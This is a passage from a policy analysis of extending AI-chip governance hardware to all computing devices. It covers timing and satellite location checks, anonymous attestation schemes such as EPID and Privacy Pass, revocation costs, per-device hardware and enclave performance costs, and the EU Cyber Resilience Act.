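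The verifier can't safely subtract a network's usual delay. If it subtracted 25 milliseconds for a mobile network, someone secretly using a fast cable could be 2,500 km further away than calculated. Repeating the test reduces the effect of congestion, since only the fastest reply matters, but it doesn't remove delays that affect every reply.

Some delays come from ordinary behaviour. When a phone from Tokyo roams in Paris, its operator often routes its data through Japan. The phone's reply to a Paris landmark would then take at least 190 milliseconds, which is consistent with the phone being almost anywhere on Earth. People who use a virtual private network (VPN) to protect their privacy would see similar delays if their traffic went through a distant server.

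Satellite links distort timing even more. A traditional communications satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator. A challenge and its reply each have to go up to the satellite and back down, which takes about 480 milliseconds in total. That delay only places the device within 48,000 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth, because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

Newer satellites fly much lower and pass data to each other by laser at nearly 300,000 km per second. In ideal conditions, a device 10,000 km away could reply in about 83 milliseconds. A verifier that assumed the signal travelled at the speed it does in fibre would wrongly place the device within 8,300 km.

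Setting v to 300,000 km per second would prevent this mistake but make every limit 50% larger. When IAPS tried that speed with real landmark delays, it found that chips might fail to prove they were nearby in more than half of cases. That failure rate would be inconvenient for data centres and unworkable for billions of consumer devices.

Location checks based on timing cannot work for many devices. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing cannot locate even an accelerator until someone installs it and connects it to a network. It would never locate a microcontroller that has no network connection.

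### Other ways to find a device

Satellite positioning and mobile networks are much more precise than timing. The precision figures below, except for registration, come from IAPS.

| Method | Typical precision | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | 10–1,000 km | A network connection and a private key | Slow connections make the area too large |
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3–100 m | A receiver and a clear signal from the sky | The owner can feed it false signals |
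| Mobile-network location | 50–500 m in most cities | A mobile radio and nearby masts | It doesn't cover devices without a mobile connection |
| Registration at sale | The buyer's address | A serial number and a sales record | The record goes out of date |

GPS receivers are cheap and familiar, but researchers have built equipment for about $200 that can fool them with false signals. In 2013 a University of Texas team used such signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the deception. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data, so a suitable receiver can reject forged messages, although an attacker can still record genuine signals and replay them. Many devices are also mostly used indoors, where reception is poor.

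Adding positioning to small devices would also be expensive. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys warns that constant tracking would drain batteries and require up-to-date maps of Wi-Fi hotspots and other transmitters. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon studied location tracking in 2020 and found that the secure production it required would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon instead gave its chips a key that proves who made them, which is useful against counterfeits but doesn't show where a chip is.

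A mobile operator can already estimate a phone's position from the masts within range. It can also check the phone's identity number against a list of stolen handsets and refuse to connect it. A location function in the processor would add little for a government that can already obtain the operator's records.

Registration at sale is the only method in the table that works for a device with no power or network. It records who was first responsible for the device, which may be enough for an expensive accelerator that rarely changes hands. People often give away, resell and lose ordinary devices, so the register would need continual updates from the public.

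### What location would be for

Today, location checks on accelerators are meant to detect smuggling into China. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips there in 2024 and 2025. A chip that can't be confirmed to be outside China is therefore a useful lead, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips.

Phones and laptops are sold openly in most countries, so finding one abroad is little evidence of wrongdoing. The United Nations counted about 1.4 billion international tourist arrivals in 2024. If each traveller carried one phone, there were about 6,000 lawful phone entries for every AI chip smuggled into China, at the estimated rate of smuggling. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location needs context even for accelerators, because a chip in Singapore could be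 serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

A government could still use location to apply different rules in different countries. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in one region. For example, a laptop might lose its fast matrix arithmetic when its owner takes it into a sanctioned country. Ordinary travellers would find this hard to avoid, but an organised group could buy equipment to fake the laptop's location. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests a more welcome use, in which cloud customers check that a provider is processing their data where the law requires. This would need location checks on servers but not on customers' own devices.

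Location checks might also reveal a large number of devices in one place. IAPS thought this would be impractical if the error was more than several kilometres, and even with accurate locations, an office tower full of laptops is not suspicious. A warehouse holding the 1.2 million gaming cards from the earlier 10^26 FLOP example would be suspicious, but it would also draw hundreds of megawatts, so the electricity company would notice it first. If the same cards were in 1.2 million homes, their locations would look normal.

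The most practical use of location checks would be to help inspectors find a device that had raised an alarm. They would need an address, which timing can't provide. The regulator would have to collect satellite or mobile-network positions instead, which would give it a record of where most people live and travel. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG device could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing its exact location, but that would not help inspectors find it.

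## Attestation that does not identify the owner

Ordinary attestation can expose people who have done nothing wrong to tracking, as collecting everyone's location would. Each device signs with its own key and shows its own certificate, so anyone who collects the signatures can recognise the device again. If a bank, a newspaper and a regulator pooled the certificates they had seen, they could follow one laptop from site to site, and a single purchase with a delivery address would link the whole record to a name.

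Giving every device the same key would hide which device made a signature, but once somebody extracted that key from one device and published it, verifiers could no longer tell genuine devices from fakes, as Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*. Cryptographers have developed four better methods.

### A trusted intermediary

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the security chips in most PCs, first chose to use an intermediary to hide a chip's identity from verifiers. Each chip has a permanent key. To deal with a verifier, it creates a temporary key and sends the public half to the intermediary, using the permanent key to prove that the temporary key is its own. If the permanent key is on the intermediary's list of genuine chips, the intermediary issues a certificate for the temporary key. The verifier sees only this certificate, so it can't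 track a chip that gets a new one for each visit.

The intermediary, however, learns which device asked and when. If it colluded with a verifier or leaked its records, the verifier could identify every visitor. Camenisch adds in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* that the intermediary takes part in every transaction, so it has to be always online yet as secure as a certificate authority that normally works offline. In 2004 it was unclear who would run such a service. Manufacturers now run similar ones. Before Apple issues an attestation certificate, for example, its servers match the device to a key that Apple recorded at the factory and that lasts for the device's lifetime.

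Attestation through an intermediary is the easiest method for a regulator, because the intermediary can withdraw trust from a device by deleting one key from its list. It can also spot a copied key, because the devices sharing it would together request far too many certificates for one device.

### Proving membership of a group

Direct anonymous attestation, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed in 2004, needs no intermediary during visits. The manufacturer certifies a secret number inside the device without seeing it. The device later uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the verifier that it holds a certified secret, without revealing anything else. The verifier learns that a genuine device signed, but neither the verifier nor the manufacturer can work out which one.

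A toy example shows how this works. All results are remainders after division by 23. The device's secret is f = 7. It picks a random base, B = 4, and computes a tag, K = B^f. Since 4^7 is 16,384, the tag is 8. The device sends the pair (4, 8) and proves that it knows the power connecting them:

1. The device picks a random number, r = 3, and sends 4^3, which gives 18.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, c = 5.
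3. The device sends s = r − c × f = 3 − 35 = −32. Powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps here, so this is the same as 1.
4. The verifier computes 4^s × 8^c = 4 × 8^5, gets 18, and sees that it matches the number from step 1.

Someone who didn't know f could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The answer s doesn't reveal f because the verifier doesn't know r. Camenisch suggests using challenges with about a thousand possible values and repeating the test eight times, so a cheat's chance of passing is roughly one in 10^24. The full scheme proves in much the same way that the manufacturer certified f. Anyone could find a secret as small as 7 by trial and error, so real schemes use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits.

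On its next visit the device might pick the base 3, which gives the tag 2. With full-sized numbers, nobody has a practical way to tell that (4, 8) and (3, 2) came from the same secret.

A verifier can also require a particular base. If it derives the base from its own name, each device produces the same tag on every visit, so the verifier can link those visits to each other but not to visits elsewhere. If the verifier changes the base daily, it can link only visits made on the same day.

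This could work well for usage licences. A regulator could set a new base each month and issue one licence per tag. A device that requested a licence twice in December would show the same tag both times, but its January tag would not be visibly connected to the December one. If a thief copied one key into a thousand machines, they would all show the same tag. The licence would have to be tied to a random number from the chip, as in Petrie's 2025 design, rather than to the chip's ID number.

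Intel developed a version called Enhanced Privacy ID, or EPID. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) describes it as deployed in billions of chips, so anonymous attestation has already reached roughly the scale a universal scheme would need. But Intel closed its EPID attestation service for secure enclaves on April 2, 2025, because many of the products that used it were no longer supported. Its newer products use ordinary signatures, with a key that Intel describes as unique to the processor package or the machine. Those products are mostly for servers, whose owners have less reason to hide which machine is attesting. A universal scheme would need manufacturers to bring back the anonymous version.

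### Blind-signed tokens

Privacy Pass is a design for anonymous tokens that websites can accept in place of an identity. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work between an attester that checks the device, an issuer that signs tokens, and the website that accepts them. Apple's Private Access Tokens follow this design and let people skip the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

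1. The website sends the phone a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The phone converts the challenge into a number, disguises it with a random factor, and sends it to Apple's attester.
3. Apple checks the phone using certificates in its secure enclave, and confirms that the owner's account is in good standing. It can also limit how often a phone asks.
4. The issuer, a company such as Cloudflare or Fastly, signs the disguised number without being able to read it.
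5. The phone removes the random factor, which leaves a valid signature on the original number, and passes this token to the website.

Apple knows the device and the account but not which website the client is visiting. According to Fastly's *Private Access Tokens*, the issuer learns only that it issued a token to some valid client, and the website's operator learns only that a valid client visited.

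The separation is weaker if these companies share records. A token issued at 10:00:03 and a token spent at 10:00:04 probably belong to the same phone. When one company plays several roles, Davidson and colleagues therefore want users to wait between getting and spending a token, or to connect through an anonymising network. An issuer could also mark tokens secretly. One extra bit, set to 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else, is enough to track that person, and 34 bits could give each of 10 billion devices its own number. For this reason, most token types leave no room for extra data.

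Apple can refuse to issue tokens to a device it knows is bad. But a website that catches someone misbehaving can't tell Apple which device to refuse, because the token doesn't identify the device. Someone can also move a token to another device. Researchers have taken access tokens for Apple's AI service from one Mac and used them on another, drawing on the victim's allowance.

### Proofs of a single property

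A verifier often needs only one fact, not the owner's identity. For example, a phone holding a digital ID signed by a government can prove to a website that its owner is over 18 without revealing their name, their date of birth or the signature itself, which would be as identifying as a serial number. The government knows who holds the ID but not where they use it.

FlexHEG's signed claims about training FLOP would similarly reveal one fact about a chip's work, and Petrie and colleagues would let many devices combine their detailed records into one claim about the total. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that private checks on the chip itself would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. This seems too optimistic for ordinary devices, because the memo assumes hardware that nobody can bypass without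 destroying it. If a laptop's owner can feed its counter false readings, a proof based on them will be mathematically valid but its conclusion will be wrong.

| Method | Who can identify the device | What the verifier learns | How to withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary, at every certificate request | The device is genuine | Delete the device's key from a list |
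| Group membership | Nobody, unless the device's key leaks | A genuine device signed | List the leaked key or a bad signature |
| Blind-signed tokens | The attester, when the device asks for tokens | Someone obtained a valid token | Refuse further tokens |
| Proof of one property | Whoever issued the signed document, at enrolment | The property holds | Let documents expire, or require a further proof that this one is still valid |

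### Withdrawing trust from one device

A regulator that finds a compromised device wants every verifier to reject it from then on, but verifiers can't do that if nobody can tell devices apart. EPID solves this problem with two lists, which Brickell and Li describe in detail in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*.

The first list holds leaked keys. If the secret 7 is posted online, a verifier can compute 4^7 and 3^7, get 8 and 2, and recognise both earlier visits. Everything the device ever signed becomes traceable. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty, although the device's owner might be the victim of a hack.

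The second list deals with stolen keys that thieves keep secret. In Brickell and Li's example, an attacker uses a stolen key to obtain a key for protected films and hides the film key in copying software. Investigators extract the film key, find the signature the attacker used to request it, and put that signature on the list. From then on, every device must prove that it did not make any of the listed signatures.

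Suppose the list contains (4, 8). An honest device with the secret 5 would compute 4^5 and get 12. It could show 12 to the verifier to prove that its tag isn't 8, but it would show the same 12 to every verifier that used this list, and they could use it to track the device. Jeudy and Sanders explain how the original version of EPID avoids this. The device first raises both listed numbers to a new random power. With the power 3, (4, 8) becomes (18, 6). The honest device computes 18^5 and gets 3, which differs from 6. The revoked device, whose secret is 7, computes 18^7 and gets 6, so it fails. If the honest device uses the power 2 on its next visit, the pair becomes (16, 18) and the device gets 6, which differs from 18. Each device also has to prove that it did these calculations correctly.

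The device needs a separate proof for every entry, so the cost grows in proportion to the list. The main cost is exponentiation, which means raising a large number to a large power. In Brickell and Li's scheme, a list of n signatures requires

- 4 + 3n exponentiations for the device to sign
- 3 + 2n exponentiations for the verifier to check, plus one other fixed operation.

The table assumes that a processor core performs 10,000 exponentiations a second and that 10 billion devices each sign once a day. It leaves out the fixed operation.

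| Signatures on the list | Time for the device to sign | Size of the list | Cores needed to check all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 milliseconds | 640 bytes | 270 |
| 10,000 | 3 seconds | 640 kilobytes | 230,000 |
| 1 million | 5 minutes | 64 megabytes | 23 million |

Brickell and Li expected revocation to be rare, because a stolen or resold device is still genuine and only an extracted key needs revoking. If people extracted keys from one device in a million, the revocation list would have 10,000 entries. A phone could handle that, but a microcontroller that does 20 exponentiations a second would take about 25 minutes to sign. If the regulator also revoked devices for breaking rules, and 0.01% of owners broke them, the list would reach a million entries. Proving all the entries together saves a third of the device's work and half of the verifier's, so signing on a microcontroller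 would still be slow.

A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the secret from any stored tag and link everything the device had signed. Jeudy and Sanders report that one recent scheme designed to resist quantum attacks produces signatures of about 11.8 megabytes, each taking nearly 90 seconds to make, with only 1,000 entries on the list. Their own scheme keeps the zero-knowledge part the same size however long the list is, but the device must still send a small number for each entry.

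The alternative is escrowed identity, in which an authority holds a master key that reveals who made any signature. The authority can publish a token for each revoked device, so the other devices don't have to prove anything about the revocation list. *Scalable Group Signatures with Revocation* notes that verifiers still have to compare each signature with every token, so their work grows with the number of revoked devices.

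Brickell and Li rejected escrow because the authority holding the master key could identify anyone at any time without that person knowing. Under EPID, owners can at least check whether they are on the revocation list. Limiting each token to a short period reduces what verifiers can trace, but the authority can still trace everyone. If the scheme covered all computing devices, anyone who stole or commandeered the master key could identify the device behind every saved attestation.

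Short-lived permission looks like a better compromise for ordinary devices. A device could identify itself once a month to renew its licence, collect a batch of blind-signed tokens, and use them anonymously until the next renewal. The regulator could refuse to renew the licence of any device it knew to be compromised, without keeping a growing list of such devices, but it could not trace a misused token to its owner.

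### What the report gives away

An anonymous signature scheme such as EPID does very little to protect the owner's privacy if the contents of the report identify them. A record of the programs a PC has loaded, for instance, might include a law firm's case-management software and a screen reader for blind people, and that combination could point to one person in a town. If 40 optional programs were each installed on half of all devices, independently of one another, about 99% of 10 billion devices would have a unique combination.

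The verifier also sees the device's internet address unless an anonymising network hides it. Such a network adds delay, so an owner who used one would probably fail a location check based on timing. A regulator would therefore have to choose between finding out roughly where a device was and keeping its owner anonymous.

A device could reveal less about its owner by checking its own records and sending only a signed yes or no. But if the signature is anonymous and one answer out of 10 billion is "no", the regulator knows that somebody broke the rule but not who. It also can't tell which devices worked together on a training run. Anonymous attestation therefore suits rules that a verifier can enforce by refusing something, such as a licence or access to a service. It is poorly suited to investigations, which are the purpose of attestation in most proposals for AI accelerators.

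### Shutting out other systems

Google's 2023 Web Environment Integrity proposal would have let websites request a signed statement that a visitor's browser was running on a genuine, unmodified device. Google wanted to help sites detect bots and cheating. Critics, including the makers of the Firefox, Brave and Vivaldi browsers, feared that sites would turn away anyone with an unapproved browser or operating system. Google's engineers had considered making browsers withhold the statement on a small share of visits, so that no site could depend on it. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 in favour of a narrower one for web content inside Android apps. A site can exclude people without knowing who they are, so better anonymity would not have satisfied the critics.

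Apple had already released its tokens by then, as HTTP Toolkit, a maker of web-debugging software, pointed out when comparing the two. They provoked far less opposition, probably because few websites could realistically turn away everyone without an Apple device. The blog Educated Guesswork notes that Privacy Pass began with puzzles anyone could solve, but that an attester can in principle require anything. Apple requires its own hardware and a signed-in account.

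Attestation already excludes some operating systems on phones. GrapheneOS, which is Android-based, gets security updates quickly but fails Google's stricter checks because Google hasn't certified it. Android's hardware attestation can also identify GrapheneOS by its signing key, so app developers could accept it, but many rely on Google's verdict alone. In a universal scheme, people could use only the operating systems on the regulator's approved list.

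Davidson and colleagues recommend that issuers accept several kinds of evidence, including puzzles for people whose devices can't attest. They acknowledge that a token is then only as trustworthy as the easiest way to get one. That is acceptable for blocking bots but would not work for chip regulation, because solving a puzzle proves nothing about what is inside the computer. They also warn that although having few attesters and issuers protects privacy by making more users look alike, it concentrates power in those organisations.

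### Age checks and identity wallets

Age checks are now the largest test of whether people will trust such proofs. About half of US states have some kind of online age-verification law (Barnett, 2026, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group). European Union countries are moving towards age checks through an app by the end of 2026. In July 2025, Google released its zero-knowledge software for anyone to use, building on a partnership with the German savings banks (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). The software works with the signatures that ID issuers already use. In principle, a similar method could hide the individual certificates in existing chips without new hardware.

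Amprazis (2026), in *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ*, reports that a security researcher claims to have bypassed the European age-verification app twice. Babenhauserheide (2026), in *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea*, objects that the specification only recommends that apps use zero-knowledge proofs, and expects developers to leave them out. The specification also postpones revocation and requires new attestations every three months, so the provider can regularly update what it knows about a device. People must prove their identity to an approved provider to enrol, which creates a store of identity data that criminals would want to steal.

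Barnett objects that the laws themselves mostly fail to keep children out and threaten everyone's privacy. In an earlier article, from 2025, the EFF pointed out that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop a website from demanding proof unnecessarily or recording the visitor's internet address. Supporters can fairly reply that showing a website a passport reveals far more. Critics answer that without the laws, most sites would ask for neither a passport nor a proof.

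Babenhauserheide's deeper complaint is that the app stores its attestations where the owner can't copy them, so the phone has to protect data about the owner from the owner. The designers have good reason to prevent copying, because an adult could otherwise share an anonymous proof of age with thousands of children, and nobody could trace the copies. A universal chip scheme would have the same problem on a larger scale. The less a signature reveals about the device that made it, the more the scheme depends on owners being unable to extract the key.

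## What the added hardware costs in money and speed

Keeping a private key out of its owner's reach takes extra hardware, and buyers eventually pay for it. The cost per device is roughly

cost = s + k + F/N + m

Here s is the cost of the parts, k is the cost of loading keys at the factory, F is the one-off cost of design and certification, N is the number of devices that share F, and m is the cost of servers and support over the device's life. Some controls also slow the device down.

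### Silicon and key storage

A manufacturer can build a root of trust into the main processor or buy it as a separate chip. Building it in takes up silicon. If a finished wafer costs $10,000 on a 7-nanometre production line and $3,000 on an older 22-nanometre line, each square millimetre costs about 14 cents at 7 nanometres and 4 cents at 22, before allowing for faulty chips.

Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia developed an open design called Caliptra for data-centre chips. It measures firmware and signs attestations, but leaves updates and recovery to other parts of the chip. In SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an engineer on the project says it takes up well under 1 mm² at 7 nanometres, so the silicon costs less than 14 cents. The block would take up about a tenth of a percent of an H100, which measures 814 mm². But Caliptra is far too big for the smallest devices. The version in Hot Chips' *Caliptra*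 (2023) has 416 kilobytes of memory, and CHIPS Alliance lists twice as much instruction and data memory for version 2.1. A microcontroller that sells for under a dollar often has less than 32 kilobytes of working memory.

OpenTitan, an open design maintained by the non-profit lowRISC, does more and includes defences against people who probe the chip. Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, fitted it into a 22-nanometre test chip, where it took up 1.7 mm² out of 7.28 mm², or about 7 cents of silicon but 23% of the chip. The largest part was the flash controller and its memory, which filled about 35% of the OpenTitan block even after the team cut the main storage to 64 kilobytes. The team used ordinary working memory, which takes more room than flash, so a commercial version could be smaller. They concluded that OpenTitan would not fit in small chips without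 further cuts, such as removing the circuit that speeds up signatures, which takes up another 11% of the block.

Engineers are designing a smaller version for wearables and microcontrollers and expect to finish testing it in the first half of 2027, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026).

Academic designs vary just as much. The enclave in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) increased the area of two test chips by 14% to 17.5% and their power use by 12% to 18%. *AuthenTree* (2025) needs only 0.007 mm² at 14 nanometres, but it only checks that the separate pieces of silicon in a multi-part chip are genuine.

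The smallest widely used scheme for device identity is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. The chip holds a secret number, U. Each time it starts, permanent code computes

D = H(U, H(firmware))

where H is a hash formula. The code passes D to the firmware and blocks access to U until the next restart. The firmware derives its signing key from D, so altered firmware gets a different key and can't use the device's certificate. This takes little more than 256 bits of protected storage, a hash program and a lock. *GAROTA* (2021) gives an idea of how cheap such small additions are. It guarantees that a chosen piece of code will run when a particular event occurs, and it added 2.3% more logic and 4.8% more registers to a tiny processor core, with no measurable slowdown.

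Separate chips cost more because each needs its own package and space on the circuit board. STMicroelectronics sells a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip found in most PCs, for $5.41, or $2.64 each in orders of 500. DigiKey lists an Infineon TPM at €4.47, or €2.49 each in orders of 2,500. LCSC's *Microchip Tech ATECC608B-MAHCZ-T* lists a simpler chip, which stores keys and signs messages, at $2.12, or $0.80 each in orders of 1,000. Unlike a TPM, this chip doesn't keep a running record of the software a PC has loaded. Large manufacturers probably pay less than these list prices, but a dollar is a realistic price for a basic security chip.

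### Factories, laboratories and support

Each device needs its own secret, so the factory has to treat every chip slightly differently. If loading a key and issuing a certificate takes one second on a test machine that costs 3 cents a second to run, k is 3 cents. Doing this for 30 billion microcontrollers a year would take about 950 machines running around the clock. Securing the process may cost far more. Infineon estimates that secure production for location tracking would add $3 per microcontroller, which suggests that secure production can cost more than the silicon.

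Certification is a one-off cost for each design. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* page says that it takes considerable effort and the help of specialised laboratories. It also says that an open design still needs memories, sensors and a source of random numbers that chip companies usually keep proprietary. If design changes and certification cost $500,000, they add half a cent per phone when spread over 100 million phones, but $50 per sensor when spread over 10,000 industrial sensors.

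The price of tamper protection depends on which attackers it must withstand. FlexHEG needs a sealed enclosure and a guarantee processor, and Petrie and colleagues want every party to an agreement to be able to monitor the supply chain for both. If all this cost $1,000 per device, it would add 2.5% to the price of a $40,000 accelerator but more than double the price of most laptops. Putting several accelerators in one enclosure would spread the cost across them.

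Servers are cheap, as the licensing calculation showed, but support is expensive. If each of the 12 million wrongful stops a year under 30-day licences cost $20 to resolve, support would cost $240 million a year. Over five years, that is about 12 cents per device, which is more than the silicon for OpenTitan costs.

### How much speed a secure enclave costs

Attestation on its own has almost no effect on speed. *EnclaveX* (2026) added an attestation system to a language model already running in a secure enclave on an Nvidia H200 and found no further slowdown. The enclave itself does slow processing, because the processor has to encrypt data that would otherwise be sent unencrypted. Checking firmware doesn't require an enclave, but a regulator might need one to protect usage records from the rest of the machine, and an owner might need one to keep a model secret from inspectors.

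*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs with two kinds of enclave, and ran language models on an H100 for comparison. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a rented H100, with requests sent at a fixed rate. It reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower speed, which are losses of 15% and 17.5% relative to normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is the most detailed study. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low figures, though they published high ones too.

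| Study | Hardware | Work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, 2025 | Intel CPUs | Running Llama 2 | Under 10% |
| Chrapek, 2025 | Nvidia H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | One Nvidia H100 | Running Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | One to eight Nvidia B200s | Running models, well-tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Nvidia B200 | Running models, poorly suited settings or workloads | 30–40% |
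| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Eight Nvidia B200s | Training | 10–13% |

On a CPU, much of the delay comes from encrypting everything the enclave writes to main memory and decrypting it when the enclave reads it back.

Encryption slows an accelerator's communication with the CPU but not its arithmetic. The CPU encrypts data before sending it to the accelerator, and in Nvidia's current software only one CPU core per accelerator does this work. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over a connection designed for about 64 in each direction. Sending a short command took 3.5 microseconds without encryption and 15.7 with it. A simulated step of text generation that needed 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long with encryption. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one batch, the slowdown fell to 4%.

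The hardware also encrypts traffic between accelerators, and batching commands doesn't help with that. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10% to 13% loss in training to this traffic. They found no increase in energy use.

These results suggest that good software can remove most of the slowdown when running models, but buyers shouldn't rely on this yet. Wang and colleagues advise operators to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity. In their tests, the larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests when encryption was on. FlexHEG might be slower still, because all traffic would also pass through its guarantee processor, but Ansari found no published estimate of how much.

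Games could also slow down if a universal scheme encrypted the link to the graphics card. A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. If it sent 100 separate commands per frame and each took 12 microseconds longer, it would lose 1.2 milliseconds, or about 7% of that time. Developers could reduce the delay by batching commands, but they would have to update old games one by one.

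### The same dollar in five devices

The table adds a one-dollar security block to five kinds of chip. The accelerator price comes from *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The other prices and the yearly shipments are round numbers.

| Chip | Price | Increase from a $1 block | Shipments per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerator | $40,000 | 0.0025% | 10 million | $10 million |
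| Laptop or desktop processor | $150 | 0.7% | 270 million | $270 million |
| Phone chip | $40 | 2.5% | 1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Router chip | $10 | 10% | 200 million | $200 million |
| Microcontroller | $0.60 | 167% | 30 billion | $30 billion |

The added hardware would cost about $32 billion a year in total, and microcontrollers account for 95% of that. Customers currently spend roughly $25 billion a year on microcontrollers, so adding the $1 block to each one would more than double that spending. Almost all the added money would be spent on chips that can't train or run a large AI model.

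A dollar is too high an estimate for a microcontroller that has the block built in. If a DICE-style identity cost 5 cents, including key loading, the microcontroller bill would fall to $1.5 billion and the total to about $3.2 billion. But some microcontrollers sell for around 10 cents, so even 5 cents would raise their price by about half. It would also buy only an identity and a firmware check, without a usage meter or serious protection against tampering by the owner.

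The new spending on laptops and phones would be lower than the table suggests, because most new ones already have a root of trust. Windows 11, for instance, officially requires a TPM.

### Why the data-centre estimate doesn't carry over

Under Plan A's estimate, reported in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first verification devices would cost single-digit billions of dollars in total, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Putting a one-dollar hardware block in every processor would cost several times that total every year.

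For a $30 billion data centre, 0.1% to 1% is $30 million to $300 million, which seems plausible for equipment that thousands of chips share. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators producing 200 million tokens a second would send out only about 40 gigabytes per second, which off-the-shelf network equipment can handle. The paper also predicts that the parts for a small trial would cost far less than the engineers and security testers.

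But the estimate covers only hardware, not lost speed. If verification required encrypted links during training and slowed the data centre by 10%, the lost computing power would be worth about $3 billion, at least ten times as much as the hardware. Plan A's figure is therefore realistic only if the verification equipment lets training run at nearly full speed.

The same percentage is much less money for ordinary devices. For an $800 laptop, 0.1% to 1% of the price is 80 cents to $8, enough for a basic security chip and perhaps a TPM. For a 60-cent microcontroller, it is at most 0.6 cents, which wouldn't pay for one second of time on the test machine.

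Buyers of AI chips would also notice a price increase less. The essay on Plan A guesses that its rules would raise AI chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year. At that rate, a 3% increase would offset about a month of falling prices.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act already pays for

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make manufacturers pay for some of this hardware anyway. The act covers most products that can connect to a network or another device, though cars and medical devices have their own rules. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they will have to protect products against unauthorised access and tampering, and fix flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. The European Commission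 estimated in 2022 that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, about 2% of the affected industries' turnover.

The Act doesn't require a root of trust, but the obvious way to comply is to sign every update and check the firmware at startup, which are both useful for hardware-enabled governance too. Every unit can check updates with the same public key, whereas attestation needs a separate secret for each unit. Manufacturers that comply with the Act would therefore already pay for much of the engineering and support that governance needs, but for little of the work of loading and guarding keys.

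Its purpose also partly conflicts with governance. Manufacturers must protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", but a governance scheme has to block changes the user wants. Users must also be able to opt out of automatic security updates, but a flexHEG device would stop working if its owner refused them for too long.

Adding governance hardware could make compliance more expensive. The Act lets manufacturers assess most ordinary products themselves, but it puts microcontrollers with security functions in a stricter category. Tamper-resistant microcontrollers fall into an even stricter category and need an outside assessment. If a regulator required tamper protection, a cheap chip could therefore need a laboratory's approval.

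### Small manufacturers

Small companies pay more per device for nearly everything. One of the simple security chips costs 2.6 times as much when bought singly as in an order of 1,000, and a $500,000 certification bill could exceed a small chip designer's profit on a product.

Companies that build devices from other people's chips are better off, because they can buy the security ready-made. STMicroelectronics supplies its TPM with keys and certificates already loaded. Microchip generates keys inside its security chips at its own factories and accepts orders for as few as ten chips. A company making 500 specialist sensors could therefore add an identity chip for about 80 cents each, plus the cost of redesigning the circuit board. It couldn't easily use an open design instead, because the existing OpenTitan chips aren't sold on the open market.

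Small companies that design their own processors have no such shortcut. They need security engineers, proprietary memory designs and a certified production process before they can sell any chips. The Cyber Resilience Act makes some allowances for small firms, including simpler paperwork and no fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first report. Exceptions would be harder to make in a governance scheme, because anyone who wanted an uncontrolled processor could buy one from an exempt company.

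## Protecting a chip from the person who owns it

Even if a chip has every required control, its owner may want to remove them. Most hardware security protects an owner from other people, but in governance, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the owner may be the attacker. Owners have physical access to the device, can work on it unnoticed for years, and can buy identical ones to practise on.

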